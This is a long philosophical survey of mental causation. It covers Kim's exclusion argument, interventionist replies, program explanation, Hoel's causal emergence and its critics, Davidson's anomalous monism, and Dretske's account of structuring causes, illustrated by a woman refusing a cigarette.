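Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, replies that the total is just the sum of the two kinds, whereas philosophers who deny that beliefs reduce to neurons think a belief is something more. He also compares the hypothesis that Ana's belief and her neural firing both cause the movement with the hypothesis that only the firing does. Telling them apart would require changing the belief while keeping the firing the same, which is impossible. Woodward's amended theory nevertheless always favours the first,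 so Baumgartner says it begs the question against epiphenomenalists.

Woodward answers that if two hypotheses imply the same result for every possible intervention, they do not differ causally and are two diagrams of one causal structure. Baumgartner points out that the choice of diagram is then only a convention, and people could just as well choose to draw as few arrows as possible.

Baumgartner is right that no such experiment could refute this kind of epiphenomenalism, and for the same reason none could support it. But experiments can still test whether a higher-level variable has the same effect however it is changed. Raising someone's total cholesterol, for example, has no single effect on heart disease, because the effect depends on which kind has risen. Beliefs might turn out the same way. Perhaps persuading Ana that she is a non-smoker would make her refuse cigarettes, while hypnotizing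 her into the same belief would not. If every way of producing the belief led to the same behaviour, the belief would be a much better candidate for a cause.

Without a requirement of this kind, the amended definition counts too many things as causes. If someone files a key's teeth flat, the key no longer looks like a mountain range and no longer opens the lock. Because the definition allows the teeth to change along with the resemblance, it counts the resemblance as a cause of the lock's opening. List and Menzies's presence condition excludes the resemblance.

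Woodward (2014), in *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument*, defends a treatment that differs in some respects from List and Menzies's. According to Baumgartner, proportionality in interventionism matters to causal explanation but is not part of what causation is. On this view, crimson and red both cause the pigeon to peck, since swapping the crimson card for a green one would stop the pecking. By the same reasoning, Ana's belief and the firing of her neurons can both be causes, which is consistent with closure.

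Gebharter (2024), in *Mental causation interventionism probabilistic supervenience*, proposes a more radical solution, which is to weaken supervenience so that the physical facts make a mental state probable without guaranteeing it. An experimenter could then in principle change a belief while the neural firing stayed the same, which Baumgartner argues is impossible. But most physicalists would find this unacceptable, since it allows two people to be physically identical and still differ in what they believe.

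### Is proportionality asking too much?

Shapiro and Sober reject proportionality as a requirement on causes. In *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, Shapiro agrees that interventionism is the right answer to Kim, but thinks Woodward, List and Menzies are distracted by multiple realization. The advice not to hold a belief's physical basis fixed would be just as good if each belief had only one possible realizer. Proportionality also conflicts with ordinary judgement. A patient who recovered after taking exactly 150 mg of a drug would be surprised to hear that taking exactly 150 mg had not cured him. It seems more natural to say that his description of the cause was needlessly precise.

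Another difficulty is that whether a cause is proportional depends on how we divide up the alternatives. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that we cannot use proportionality, as interventionists define it, to choose between levels. Suppose we describe the card with a variable that has only two values, crimson and green. The pigeon pecks at the crimson card and not at the green one, so crimson matches the effect perfectly. Red is more proportional than crimson only if we also allow for scarlet cards.

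An interventionist can reply that the values of a variable should cover all the possibilities without overlapping. This deals with the crimson and green cards, but Franklin-Hall argues that a stricter requirement favours explanations that are almost empty. If the pigeon also pecks when it sees grain, "red" leaves out something that would have made it peck. The description that matches pecking most exactly is "something that makes this pigeon peck", which explains nothing. To avoid this result, we need an independent reason to prefer properties like red, and proportionality does not provide one.

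Beebee (2017), in *Epiphenomenalism for Functionalists*, accepts that difference-making probably solves the problem raised by multiple realizability, but thinks it leaves a harder one. Functionalists define a mental state by its typical causes and effects. Beebee invents a property defined in the same way. A "letter-maker" is anything in a state that typically results from her presence at her computer and typically makes a letter appear on the screen. Her cat Fang, who wants attention and is standing on the K key, is a letter-maker. If he had not been one, no "k" would have appeared. But the "k" appeared because his paw was on the key, and listing his being a letter-maker as a further cause counts the same thing twice.

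If "Ana thinks of herself as a non-smoker" meant only that she was in some state that makes people refuse cigarettes, it would be as uninformative as saying that Fang is a letter-maker. Her colleague means more, since the belief also predicts what Ana will write on a medical form and which hotel room she will book. This makes the explanation informative, but Beebee could agree and still deny that the property is causally relevant. She argues that functionalists can accept this conclusion, because mental properties would remain useful in explanations and mental events would still be causes.

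### Program explanation

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit offer a compromise between Kim and his critics. They imagine a sealed glass flask that cracks when the water in it boils. One molecule strikes the glass hard enough to break a bond, and the crack begins there. If that molecule had been elsewhere, another would have done the same, because water at that temperature was practically certain to contain some molecule with enough energy in the right place.

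Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programs for" the crack. The temperature ensures that some molecule will cause the crack, as a computer program ensures that some circuit will do what is needed without itself moving any electrons. In their terms, the molecule is causally efficacious and the temperature is causally relevant. On this view, Ana's belief ensures that some pattern of firing will make her refuse.

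List and Menzies would count the temperature as the cause of the crack in the same flask, and the particular molecule as too specific to be one. They could still agree with Jackson and Pettit about everything that happens in the flask. But Jackson and Pettit reserve efficacy for the lower level, so Kim could accept their whole description and say that it confirms his view. Jackson and Pettit do explain why the temperature is worth mentioning even to someone who knows that the molecule's path accounts for this crack. We can infer from the temperature that a flask just like it would have cracked too.

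Bliss and Fernandez, in *Program explanation and higher-order properties*, argue that program explanation secures the autonomy of only some explanations in the special sciences, because it overlooks the difference between higher-level and higher-order properties. Philosophers usually call a property higher-level if it belongs to a whole and not to its parts, as temperature belongs to the water and not to any one molecule. A higher-order property is the property of having some other property that plays a certain role. Bliss and Fernandez think program explanation does not cover higher-order properties. If they are right, the flask example is a poor guide to mental states as functionalists define them.

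### Dependence or production

Kim would not have seen the pigeon as a counterexample to his principle, because he thought of causation as production, not difference-making. In his view, Ana's case involves a single causal process, which runs from her neurons to her muscles. Her belief would have to "ride piggyback" on that process, and he asked what would justify counting the process as the belief's own.

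List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained clearly what production is. Kim referred to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who treated it as basic and did not define it. Woodward suggested that producing an effect might mean guaranteeing it under a wide range of conditions. But a man who takes a contraceptive pill is guaranteed not to become pregnant, and the pill is not the cause. Difference-making is more clearly defined and closer to scientific practice, since a randomized trial tests whether a treatment makes a difference.

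But production still has some appeal. The death of the man shot by two gunmen at once depends on neither shot alone, but both shots seem to be causes because each bullet did damage. If Ana would have refused anyway because her boss was watching, we can still ask which of the two reasons actually led her to refuse. Tracing the process behind her refusal seems a better way to answer that than asking only what would have happened otherwise.

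The production account has more trouble explaining why something fails to happen. Hofstadter's domino stays up because no signal reaches it, and a signal that never arrives cannot pass on any energy. If all causes worked by passing on energy, neither the prime input nor the domino's motionless neighbour would have kept it standing, and nor would anything else in the network. Yet adding one to the input would make the domino fall.

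The same problem arises in Ana's neck. The energy that shortens a muscle comes from chemicals already stored in its fibres, not from the nerve impulse. The impulse releases calcium inside the fibres, and the calcium shifts a protein that had been preventing the muscle's filaments from gripping one another, so the filaments can pull. If a cause must provide the energy for its effect, Ana's motor neurons did not move her head any more than her belief did. A defender of production could say that removing an obstacle also counts as producing what follows. But the removal is connected to the contraction by dependence, since the muscle would have stayed slack if the obstacle had remained.

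## Measuring causation at different scales

We can use difference-making to determine whether a belief is a cause, but not how strong a cause it is. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks we can measure causal strength in bits, and that a system described in broad terms sometimes has stronger causal relationships than the same system described in full detail. He calls this causal emergence. If he is right, a higher-level state could have a better claim to causal power than its realizer, which is the opposite of what Kim's exclusion argument concludes.

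Hoel developed the idea in 2013 with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi. Critics mostly discuss the version in Hoel's *When the map is better than the territory* (2016).

### Effective information

Hoel's measure, effective information, treats a whole system as the subject of a randomized trial. An experimenter puts the system into one of its possible states, chosen at random with every state equally likely, and sees which state comes next. The effective information is the number of bits that the starting state provides about the next one:

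EI = H(next) − H(next | start)

H(next) is the uncertainty about the next state when the starting state is unknown, and H(next | start) is the average uncertainty that remains once the starting state is known. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Choosing the starting state at random is an intervention in Woodward's sense.

Hoel's blog post *A primer on causal emergence*, on The Intrinsic Perspective, gives simple examples of effective information. If a light is on whenever its switch is up and off whenever it is down, the effective information is 1 bit. If the bulb fails one time in five when the switch is up, the effective information drops to 0.61 bits. A dial with 256 settings, each producing a different brightness, has 8 bits. A switch that does nothing has none, and neither does one that turns the light on or off at random.

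### Eight states or two

Hoel's main example is a system with eight possible states. Each of the first seven states can lead to any of those seven, including itself, with a probability of one in seven. State 8 always leads to itself.

If we start equally often in each state, the next state is equally likely to be any of the eight, so H(next) is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The uncertainty about the next state is zero after state 8 and log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits after any of the other seven. The effective information is therefore 3 − ⅞ × 2.81 ≈ 0.54 bits.

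We can group the first seven states as A and leave state 8 on its own as B. Each group always leads to itself. If we start equally often in each group, the effective information is 1 bit. By Hoel's measure, this simpler description contains nearly twice as much causation as the original.

The gain comes from removing noise. Knowing that the system is in state 3 rather than state 5 doesn't help predict what it will do next, so the distinction only adds uncertainty. Removing redundancy has the same effect. In a blog post about Hoel's work, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson changes the example so that nothing is random and the first seven states all lead to state 1. The effective information is again 0.54 bits for the eight states and 1 bit for the two groups.

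Hoel combines the two sources in one formula:

EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ *n*

Determinism is 1 if there is no noise, degeneracy is 0 if there is no redundancy, and *n* is the number of states. Grouping makes *n* smaller, which by itself lowers the total, so grouping raises the total only if it removes enough noise or redundancy to compensate. In Hoel's example, log₂ *n* falls from 3 to 1, but the part in brackets rises from 0.18 to 1.

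If every state led to a single next state and no two states led to the same one, grouping states could only lose information. Conway's Game of Life has no noise, but it has redundancy, since an empty grid and a grid with one living cell both lead to an empty grid. Hoel considers it an open question whether the most basic level of physics has noise or redundancy.

He compares grouping to the codes engineers use to send messages over noisy lines. Suppose a line can carry four different signals but scrambles three of them with one another. A sender who uses all four can send twelve binary digits in six signals, two per signal, but many will arrive wrong. If she treats the three scrambled signals as one, she needs twelve signals, but every digit arrives correctly.

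Hoel expects brains to work similarly. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, he imagined two groups of ten neurons. When six neurons in the first group fire, about six in the second group fire, but which ones is nearly random. Someone could therefore predict how many neurons in the second group will fire by counting the active neurons in the first, but could not predict the exact pattern even by recording every neuron. He described causal emergence as a way of claiming "that your agent description is really real".

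### Starting from the same place

Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, argues that the gain comes from an unfair comparison. When Hoel measures the eight states, he starts in state 8 one time in eight. When he measures the two groups, he starts in group B half the time, although B is only another name for state 8. If we use the same starting chances at both levels, the difference disappears:

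| Chance of starting in state 8 | Eight states | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| One in eight | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| One in two | 1 bit | 1 bit |

For the second row, we start in state 8 half the time and in each of the other states one time in fourteen. H(next) is then about 2.40 bits and H(next | start) about 1.40, so the difference is 1 bit. Hoel compares the top-left entry in the table with the bottom-right one.

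If both descriptions use the same starting probabilities, the grouped description cannot provide more information about what comes next than the exact one, because anyone who knows the exact state can work out which group it belongs to.

In his blog post, Hoel replies that the two levels should not use the same probabilities for their starting states. To test a light switch, we put it up half the time and down half the time. If we had to start the switch in every arrangement of its atoms equally often, the result would depend on how many arrangements count as "up" and how many as "down". We would then need to count arrangements of atoms to find out how strongly a switch controls a bulb, which is absurd.

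This is a good reason to test the switch with it up half the time and down half the time. But a physicist could describe the same trial atom by atom, and her description would contain at least as much information about the bulb. Hoel objects that she would be treating the lower level as if it were the higher one, because she would be choosing atomic arrangements according to the position of the switch. That is true, but it does not explain how the higher level could contain something the lower level lacks. His comparison with noisy lines leads to the same conclusion. Engineers define the capacity of a line as the most information it can carry under any choice of inputs. For the eight states, that is 1 bit, so the grouped description reaches the lower level's limit without exceeding it.

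### Cholesterol and ambiguous interventions

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object to how Hoel intervenes on a group. To set the system to group A, he puts it into each of the seven states equally often and averages the results. The average can be misleading unless all seven states have the same effect on what happens next.

The standard example of the problem is total cholesterol, which Woodward also discussed. A doctor could bring a patient's total to 200 with 150 units of the harmful low-density kind and 50 of the protective high-density kind, or with 120 and 80. The second mix would be better for the patient, although the total is the same. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* considers a study in which patients who kept their total at a medium level were 20 per cent less likely to develop heart disease. We could not conclude that a medium total protects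 people, because the result might depend on how those patients reached it.

One of the paper's reviewers doubted that this counts against Hoel. If the two kinds of cholesterol have opposite effects, adding them together should weaken the connection with heart disease, so a method that selects strong connections would reject the total. But a small change to Hoel's example shows that his method sometimes selects an ambiguous group. Suppose state 7 leads to state 8 three times in ten and otherwise behaves as before. The eight states now have about 0.53 bits of effective information and the two groups have about 0.87, so the method still gives the groups a higher score. Yet putting the system in group A has no definite effect, because the chance of moving to B is 30 per cent from state 7 and zero from any other state in A. Hoel's method averages these to about 4 per cent, which is not the actual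 chance for any state in the group.

Eberhardt and Lee also show that Hoel's method can give different results depending on whether we group the states before or after skipping some time steps. They trace both problems to his averaging and to his assumption that all starting states are equally likely, which is not a fact about the system.

### Causal abstraction

Researchers who work on causal models have a stricter test for a higher-level description. It is a causal abstraction of the lower-level one if intervening and then summarizing gives the same result as summarizing and then intervening. If τ is the rule that assigns each lower-level state to a higher-level one, the test is:

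τ(what follows *x* at the lower level) = what follows τ(*x*) at the higher level

This must hold for every lower-level state *x* that an experimenter might produce. If the system is partly random, the two sides must give the same probabilities.

Hoel's original grouping passes. If we put the system into state 3 and let it run, it ends up in A. We get the same result if we note that state 3 is in A and use the rule that A leads to A. The altered version fails because the rule for A gives the wrong chance of reaching B for each of the seven states.

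A summary is faithful only relative to the effects we want to explain. Total cholesterol fails as a summary for heart disease, but it could work for a disease that depended only on the total, as *But where do the variables of my causal model come from* points out. In Hofstadter's domino computer, "the input is prime" is a faithful summary if we want to explain whether the divisor stretch falls, but not how long the machine runs, because a large prime takes longer to test than a small one.

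The test requires that Ana be equally likely to refuse, in the same circumstances, whichever pattern of firing amounts to her thinking of herself as a non-smoker. This is close to what List and Menzies call realization-insensitivity, but it also allows for chance.

A description can pass the test without being useful. If we put all eight of Hoel's states into a single group, that group always leads to itself, so the description is perfectly faithful but uninformative. Effective information rules out this grouping because it is zero bits for any system with only one state. According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), the original theory used the grouping with the most effective information without requiring it to be faithful. Later researchers added a requirement that the grouped states predict the lower-level ones to a certain accuracy.

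### Powers or explanations

Even a faithful grouping with a high score might not have any causal power of its own. Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, accepts that effective information tracks something worth knowing, but thinks that what it tracks is a feature of causal explanations. Hoel relies on interventionism, which is mainly an account of how scientists test and use causal claims. Dewhurst doubts that it can show that anything has new causal powers.

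He adds that every intervention on a group is also an intervention on the states that make it up. If grouping the first seven states created additional causal power, we would expect something to change at the lower level, but only our description changes. In his view, Hoel has provided a way to identify Dennett's real patterns by calculating which description is most informative about the effects of intervening.

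This is a fair description of the eight-state system, but it depends on a contrast that people who define causation as difference-making reject. List and Menzies would say that if the system stays in A because it was in A, and not because it was in state 3, then A is the cause, and there is no further question about powers. Dewhurst's argument will mainly persuade people who, like Kim, expect a cause to produce its effect.

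### Hoel's revised theory

Hoel now agrees that the first version had flaws. He set out a replacement in *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) and published it as *Quantifying emergent complexity* (2026). The new theory starts from a cause's sufficiency, which is the probability of the effect given the cause, and its necessity, which is 1 minus the probability of the effect without the cause. Determinism and low degeneracy extend these ideas to whole systems.

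The main change is that Hoel no longer multiplies by log₂ *n*, so a level's score is now determinism minus degeneracy. The score is 1 if every state leads to exactly one next state and no two lead to the same one. The first version selected only the level with the highest total, and Hoel was uncomfortable that this could exclude the lower level altogether. Now several levels can contribute. We merge states one step at a time, from the most detailed description to the coarsest useful one, and credit each level with what it adds to the score.

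Here is the result of applying this procedure to the original eight-state system, merging the first seven states one by one:

| Number of states | Score | Added at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

The lowest level keeps its 0.18, and the last merger contributes the most. Hoel calls systems like this "top-heavy". He also measures how evenly the gains are spread over the steps, a quantity he calls emergent complexity. It is 1.67 bits for one top-heavy system and 2.56 bits for a similar system with more structure at intermediate levels.

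The new theory can detect emergence where the old one could not. Suppose eight states form two blocks of four, and each state leads at random to any state in its own block. The effective information is 1 bit for both the states and the blocks, so the old theory detects no gain, but the new score rises from 0.33 for the states to 1 for the blocks.

Hoel also says that the theory no longer depends on starting equally often in every state, and he demonstrates gains in a case where both levels share the same starting chances. This is correct, but the grouped level gains without providing more information, which weakens the reply to Aaronson. If we start in state 8 half the time at both levels, the eight states and the two groups each carry 1 bit. The score divides this by the most each level could carry, which is 3 bits for eight states and 1 bit for two groups, giving 0.33 and 1. The grouped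 level scores higher because it uses all of its smaller capacity.

Reliability is worth measuring, but it is not the same as the amount of causal influence. Hoel once recommended effective information because it distinguishes a dial with 256 settings from a switch with two, but the new score gives both a 1. He allows researchers to include the number of states again if they want to choose a single level.

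The 2026 paper makes more progress on ambiguous interventions. Hoel discards any grouping that does not preserve the behaviour of the states beneath it over time. In response to Dewhurst's objection, Hoel says the gains at higher levels are irreducible by definition, even when the levels themselves are reducible, but a definition cannot settle whether the gains are new powers or features of a better explanation.

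### Other measures of causation

Aaronson's objection would matter less if other measures of causation also favoured higher levels. *Consilience in Causation* (2025), which Hoel co-wrote, compares over a dozen measures from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields. Nearly all combine sufficiency and necessity in some way, and several are the same formula under different names.

The main test used a system of 16 states in two halves of eight. The system always jumps from one half to the other, so a description that groups the states by half is perfectly regular. The researchers varied the noise and redundancy among the individual states, and they chose the alternatives to each cause in three ways. Every measure showed causal emergence in some conditions, and the gains were largest when noise and redundancy were high. When the individual states had neither, the grouped description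 usually scored worse than the detailed one.

The one exception was effective information when the researchers set the probability of each starting state from the system's own long-run behaviour. It showed no gain on average, because in that case it is ordinary mutual information, which cannot be higher for the grouped description, as Aaronson said. The researchers reply that mutual information is a poor measure of causation. If each device in a ring copies the state of the one before it, and all of them happen to be in the same state, nothing varies and the mutual information is zero, though each device still controls the next.

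The philosopher Ellery Eells proposed a measure that illustrates what the others capture. It subtracts the probability of the effect without the cause from its probability with the cause. In Hoel's eight-state system, suppose the effect is being in group A at the next step. Being in state 3 guarantees this. If the system had instead been in one of the other seven states, all equally likely, the probability would have been 6/7, so state 3 makes a difference of only about 0.14. Being in group A makes a difference of 1, because the system always stays in A and never enters it from B.

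This result does not depend on giving the levels different starting chances. If we start in state 8 half the time, the figure for state 3 rises to 0.54, but the figure for A is still 1. State 3 is a weaker cause because another member of A would have done just as well, just as the pigeon would have pecked a card of another shade of red instead of the crimson one. So higher-level causes can be stronger in the sense List and Menzies had already identified, and these measures quantify that strength.

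### Searching every grouping

A system with only eight states has 4,140 possible groupings, with many routes from the finest to the coarsest. Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, extend the revised theory to every possible grouping. They compare each grouping with every finer one from which it could be made, and keep it only if it scores higher than all of them.

Most groupings of states do badly. In one six-state system, the ungrouped description scores 0.63. Sorting the states into the right pairs raises this to 0.84, while another grouping of the same size lowers it to 0.13. A five-state system has 52 groupings, and only five of them add anything. The one that adds the most separates the states where the system starts, those it cycles through and those where it ends up, which is probably the description a person who understood the system would have chosen.

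Jansma and Hoel also design systems in which only one grouping out of 877 contributes. They use loops of states, in which the system moves to the next state 80 per cent of the time and otherwise stays where it is. Merging part of a loop does not help, but merging the whole loop produces a single state that always leads to itself.

The method sometimes picks out levels that no one would want to call real. In Hoel's original example, the first seven states behave identically, so there is no reason to merge any particular two and leave the rest separate. Yet each of the 21 ways of merging two of them raises the score by 0.03. Jansma and Hoel also dropped the check that had discarded unfaithful groupings, saying that it made no significant difference to their results. That may be true of the systems they studied, but the theory needs the check to rule out cases like total cholesterol.

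Hoel hopes that the theory will eventually apply to people. In *Now published*, on The Intrinsic Perspective, he suggests that free will requires a top-heavy system, in which a person's psychological states contribute more to her behaviour than her cells or molecules do. Nobody can yet test this on Ana. The largest networks in *Engineering Emergence* have 40 states, far fewer than a brain has, and a test would require knowing how each state of her brain leads to the next and which of those states count as thinking of herself as a non-smoker. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey of the field, notes that researchers rarely know both the detailed workings of a system and the right way to group its states.

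### Why a reductionist need not object

Aaronson accepts that higher-level causes exist. He says that he scratched his nose because it itched, not because of the Standard Model of particle physics. He also thinks that the state of his particles and the laws that govern them determine, at least probabilistically, what his nose does. He sees no contradiction between these claims, only many mechanisms to discover. He told Quanta Magazine that he could hardly find anything in one of Hoel's essays that even "the world's most orthodox reductionist" would reject.

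Hoel answered that most reductionists do not expect higher levels to have provably more causal influence than lower ones. But his proof depends on how he measures influence. The higher level has no advantage in the amount of information once both levels start with the same probabilities. It can have an advantage if the measure is whether the effect depends on one exact state or on any of a large group, and a reductionist can accept this without changing her view of physics.

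Some physicists make the more basic objection that noise is only a name for whatever a model leaves out, so a complete description of the universe would contain none. Albantakis replies that such a description would not identify any separate things, and that we need causes to pick them out. Hoel adds that a model of the whole universe leaves nobody outside to intervene, so on his account of causation there would be no causes at any level, including the lowest.

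Aaronson's reductionist can therefore say both that Ana refused because of how she thinks of herself and that the particles in Ana's brain account for every movement of her head. Kim, by contrast, would allow both claims only if Ana's thought is itself something physical.

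## Whether the content of a mental state does any causal work

A soprano can shatter a glass by singing a loud, high note. The glass breaks because of the note's pitch and loudness, and it would break even if her words meant something else or nothing at all. The philosopher Fred Dretske used this example in the late 1980s to show that something can have both a meaning and effects without having those effects because of its meaning.

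A self-model could work in the same way, even if higher-level states are causes. The content of a mental state is what it represents, and Ana's belief represents her as a non-smoker. If any other state with the same strength and the same connections to her neck muscles would also have made her shake her head, the content of her belief mattered no more than the soprano's words.

Dretske thought that beliefs would hardly be worth having if their content did no causal work. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes his view that any theory on which meaning has no causal relevance "can be rejected at the outset", and argues in response that reasons can explain an action without causing it. In its example, a man is leaving home to help a friend when his wife asks him to post a letter. His trip helps explain why he posted it, although in Dretske's terms it was her request that moved him. But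 the trip was also a cause, since she would not have asked if he had stayed at home. So the example does not show that a reason can explain an action without making a difference to it.

### Davidson's anomalous monism

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1970 that thoughts can cause movements because thoughts are physical events. He started from three principles:

1. Mental events sometimes cause physical events, and physical events sometimes cause mental ones.
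2. If one event causes another, a strict law covers them both. A strict law has no exceptions, though it may specify only probabilities.
3. There are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

Davidson defended the third principle by pointing out that we interpret other people as being as rational as possible. If Ana says she doesn't smoke and then asks for a light, her colleague will assume that she wants to light a candle, not that she has contradicted herself. Physicists follow no such rule when they describe particles, so Davidson concluded that mental and physical descriptions could never match closely enough for a strict law to connect them.

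The principles seem to conflict. If Ana's thought caused her head to move, a strict law must cover the two events, but no strict law mentions thoughts. *Anomalous Monism* explains that Davidson resolved this by holding that only fundamental physics has strict laws. The thought must therefore have physical properties that fall under such a law, which makes it a physical event. He called the view anomalous monism because it holds that mental events are physical but no strict laws govern them as mental events.

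Critics objected that on Davidson's view mental events have effects only because they are physical. *Semifactuals and Epiphenomenalism* (Šuster, 2001) quotes a comparison Ernest Sosa made in 1984. A gun goes off and kills someone. The loud noise is the shot, so in a sense the loud noise killed the victim, but he would still have died if the gun had had a silencer. Sosa thought that if Davidson was right, the fact that a desire is a desire was as irrelevant to the movement of someone's hand as the loudness was to the death.

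Davidson answered that events cause other events, but not because of any of their properties. He regarded "mental" and "physical" as two ways of describing events. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on his view, asking whether an event had an effect because it was mental or because it was physical is like asking whether it had the effect because it was described in English or in German.

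This does not deal with the soprano, because someone who refuses to talk about properties still has to say why "she sang a loud, high note" explains the broken glass and "she sang about love" does not. Davidson could say that different descriptions of a cause explain different things about its effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Properties and Causal Relevance* makes a similar point about an example from Ted Honderich, a critic of Davidson, in which someone puts a green fruit on a scale. The colour does not affect the weight the scale shows, but it may be why a customer looks at the fruit. So we have to ask whether content matters to a particular effect, such as the movement of Ana's head.

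### LePore and Loewer's reply

Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer defended Davidson in 1987 by proposing a test for when a property of a cause matters. They said that one event's having property F brings about another event's having property G if four conditions hold:

1. The first event causes the second.
2. The first event has F, and the second has G.
3. If the first event had not had F, the second would not have had G.
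4. The first event's having F and the second's having G are logically and metaphysically independent.

The pitch of the soprano's note meets the third condition, because a much lower note would have left the glass intact. The meaning of her words does not meet it, because different words on the same note would also have broken the glass. The content of Ana's thought seems to meet the condition, because she would probably not have shaken her head if she had not been thinking of herself as a non-smoker.

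Davidson can accept this, since the third condition doesn't require a strict law. Striking a match lights it only if the match is dry, there is enough oxygen, and so on. But when a match has lit, we can still say that it would not have lit if nobody had struck it.

The freeloader worry arises here too. LePore and Loewer replied that if we hold the thought fixed, the neural firing looks just as irrelevant. Louise Antony objected that Davidson cannot use this reply, because if no strict laws govern thoughts, he has no basis for saying what Ana's thought would have caused if its physical properties had been different. Her standard is too strict, because rough laws seem to be enough to support the claim about the match.

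Šuster thinks that LePore and Loewer misapply the test. When a stone breaks a bottle, the stone's mass matters, even though a slightly lighter stone would also have broken it. To find out whether a property matters, he argues, we should remove it and leave everything else unchanged, not replace it with a nearly identical one. LePore and Loewer replace Ana's neural firing with another pattern that realizes the same thought. Šuster is right that this cannot show that the firing was irrelevant. But removing the firing would also remove the thought, so we cannot use his version of the test to find out which of them mattered.

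### Content that depends on the outside world

So far, a physicalist can say that nobody could change what Ana believes without changing something in her brain. Externalists about content deny this because they hold that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's history and surroundings. On their view, Ana can have beliefs about tobacco because she has had contact with tobacco, or with people who know about it.

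Imagine a woman on a distant planet whose brain and body are exactly like Ana's. Her planet has no tobacco, but people there smoke a different plant that looks, smells and tastes the same. According to externalists, this woman has no beliefs about tobacco. When a colleague offers her a local cigarette, she shakes her head exactly as Ana does. The two women's beliefs have different contents, but their neurons receive the same signals and respond the same way.

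This makes external content a harder problem than the exclusion argument. Woodward and others could reply to Kim that it makes no sense to change a belief while holding its whole physical basis fixed. But if a belief's content depends partly on things outside the believer, those things can change while her brain stays the same. Her head then moves just as before, in the same way that the glass breaks whatever the soprano's words mean.

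Dretske compared the problem to a vending machine. A coin is a genuine quarter only if a United States mint produced it, but the machine responds only to features such as the coin's size and weight, so it accepts a good counterfeit. In a passage quoted in *It Is What You Think*, he said the prevailing wisdom among materialists is that meaning is equally irrelevant to what our brains make us do.

Some philosophers reply that Ana and the other woman share a "narrow" content, which depends only on what is inside their heads and can therefore affect what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to saying that a quarter and a perfect counterfeit share a "narrow value", which sounds like a category invented to save a theory. The comparison is a little unfair, because both women think of themselves as people who don't do what some of their colleagues do with small white sticks,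 and that helps explain why both shake their heads. Defenders of narrow content still have to say exactly what it is.

Another reply is that Ana refuses tobacco and the other woman refuses something else, so the difference in content does make a difference to their actions. This is true, but partly by definition. If Ana's movement counts as refusing tobacco only because a thought about tobacco caused it, the thought's content and the action are not independent in the way LePore and Loewer's fourth condition requires. The reply also doesn't settle whether content helps explain why her head moved at all.

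### Triggering and structuring causes

Dretske's own solution, as Lockery and Stich (1989) explain it in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. For Dretske, behaviour is a process in which a state inside a creature, C, causes a movement, M, so if someone pushes Bonnie's arm, the arm's movement isn't part of her behaviour. A triggering cause sets this process off, and a structuring cause is whatever made the creature such that C leads to M and not to some other movement. In an example from *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, while the computer's hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

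A thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the temperature changes. When the room cools below 68 degrees Fahrenheit, the strip closes a circuit and the furnace comes on. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause, but it does not explain why the strip controls a furnace. Lockery and Stich imagine a friend whose thermostat opens his garage door on warm days. We could trace the current from the strip to the door's motor and still not know why anyone had connected them. Perhaps he wanted to let the dog out, or meant it as a joke.

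Meaning is part of the structuring cause. An engineer connected the strip to the furnace because its curve indicates the temperature, which is to say that the curve reliably varies with it. If the curve had depended on humidity instead, she would have used a different part. What the strip indicates therefore helps explain why it turns on the furnace, even though only its shape closes the circuit. Dretske says the strip represents the temperature because it now has the function of indicating it. The strip can also misrepresent the temperature, for example if someone holds a lit match under it.

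The engineer has beliefs of her own, so the thermostat cannot show how meaning first comes to have effects. In animals, learning takes the engineer's place. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. Some state of its brain indicates that the light is on, and because pressing brings food only then, this state gradually comes to control the pressing. Lockery and Stich point to a similar process in the sea slug *Aplysia*, which withdraws its gill when touched. When experimenters paired activity in one sensory neuron with a shock to the tail, the slug's response to that neuron grew stronger, but its response to an unpaired neuron did not.

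We can tell a similar story about Ana. In the months after she gave up smoking, some state of her brain, C, was active when she counted the weeks since her last cigarette or noticed that her coat no longer smelled, so it indicated that she did not smoke. When she shook her head at a cigarette while C was active, a friend's praise or a morning without a cough rewarded her, and C came to cause head-shaking. Today, the sight of the packet triggers C, which moves her head through its electrical and chemical properties alone. But C has this effect because of what it used to indicate, which for Dretske makes it a belief that she is a non-smoker. It would still be that belief if she smoked three cigarettes at a wedding, because something with the function of indicating a fact can sometimes fail to do so.

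This also explains how the woman on the other planet can move exactly as Ana does while believing something different. Her C has a different history, just as two people might install identical thermostats for different reasons.

But Dretske's account requires a period in which C reliably indicated that Ana did not smoke, and many people adopt a description of themselves before it is true. If Ana began telling herself that she was a non-smoker on her first morning without a cigarette, and this helped her get through the week, C caused refusals before it indicated anything about her habits. The account fits self-models that people learn from their own past behaviour better than those that begin as resolutions.

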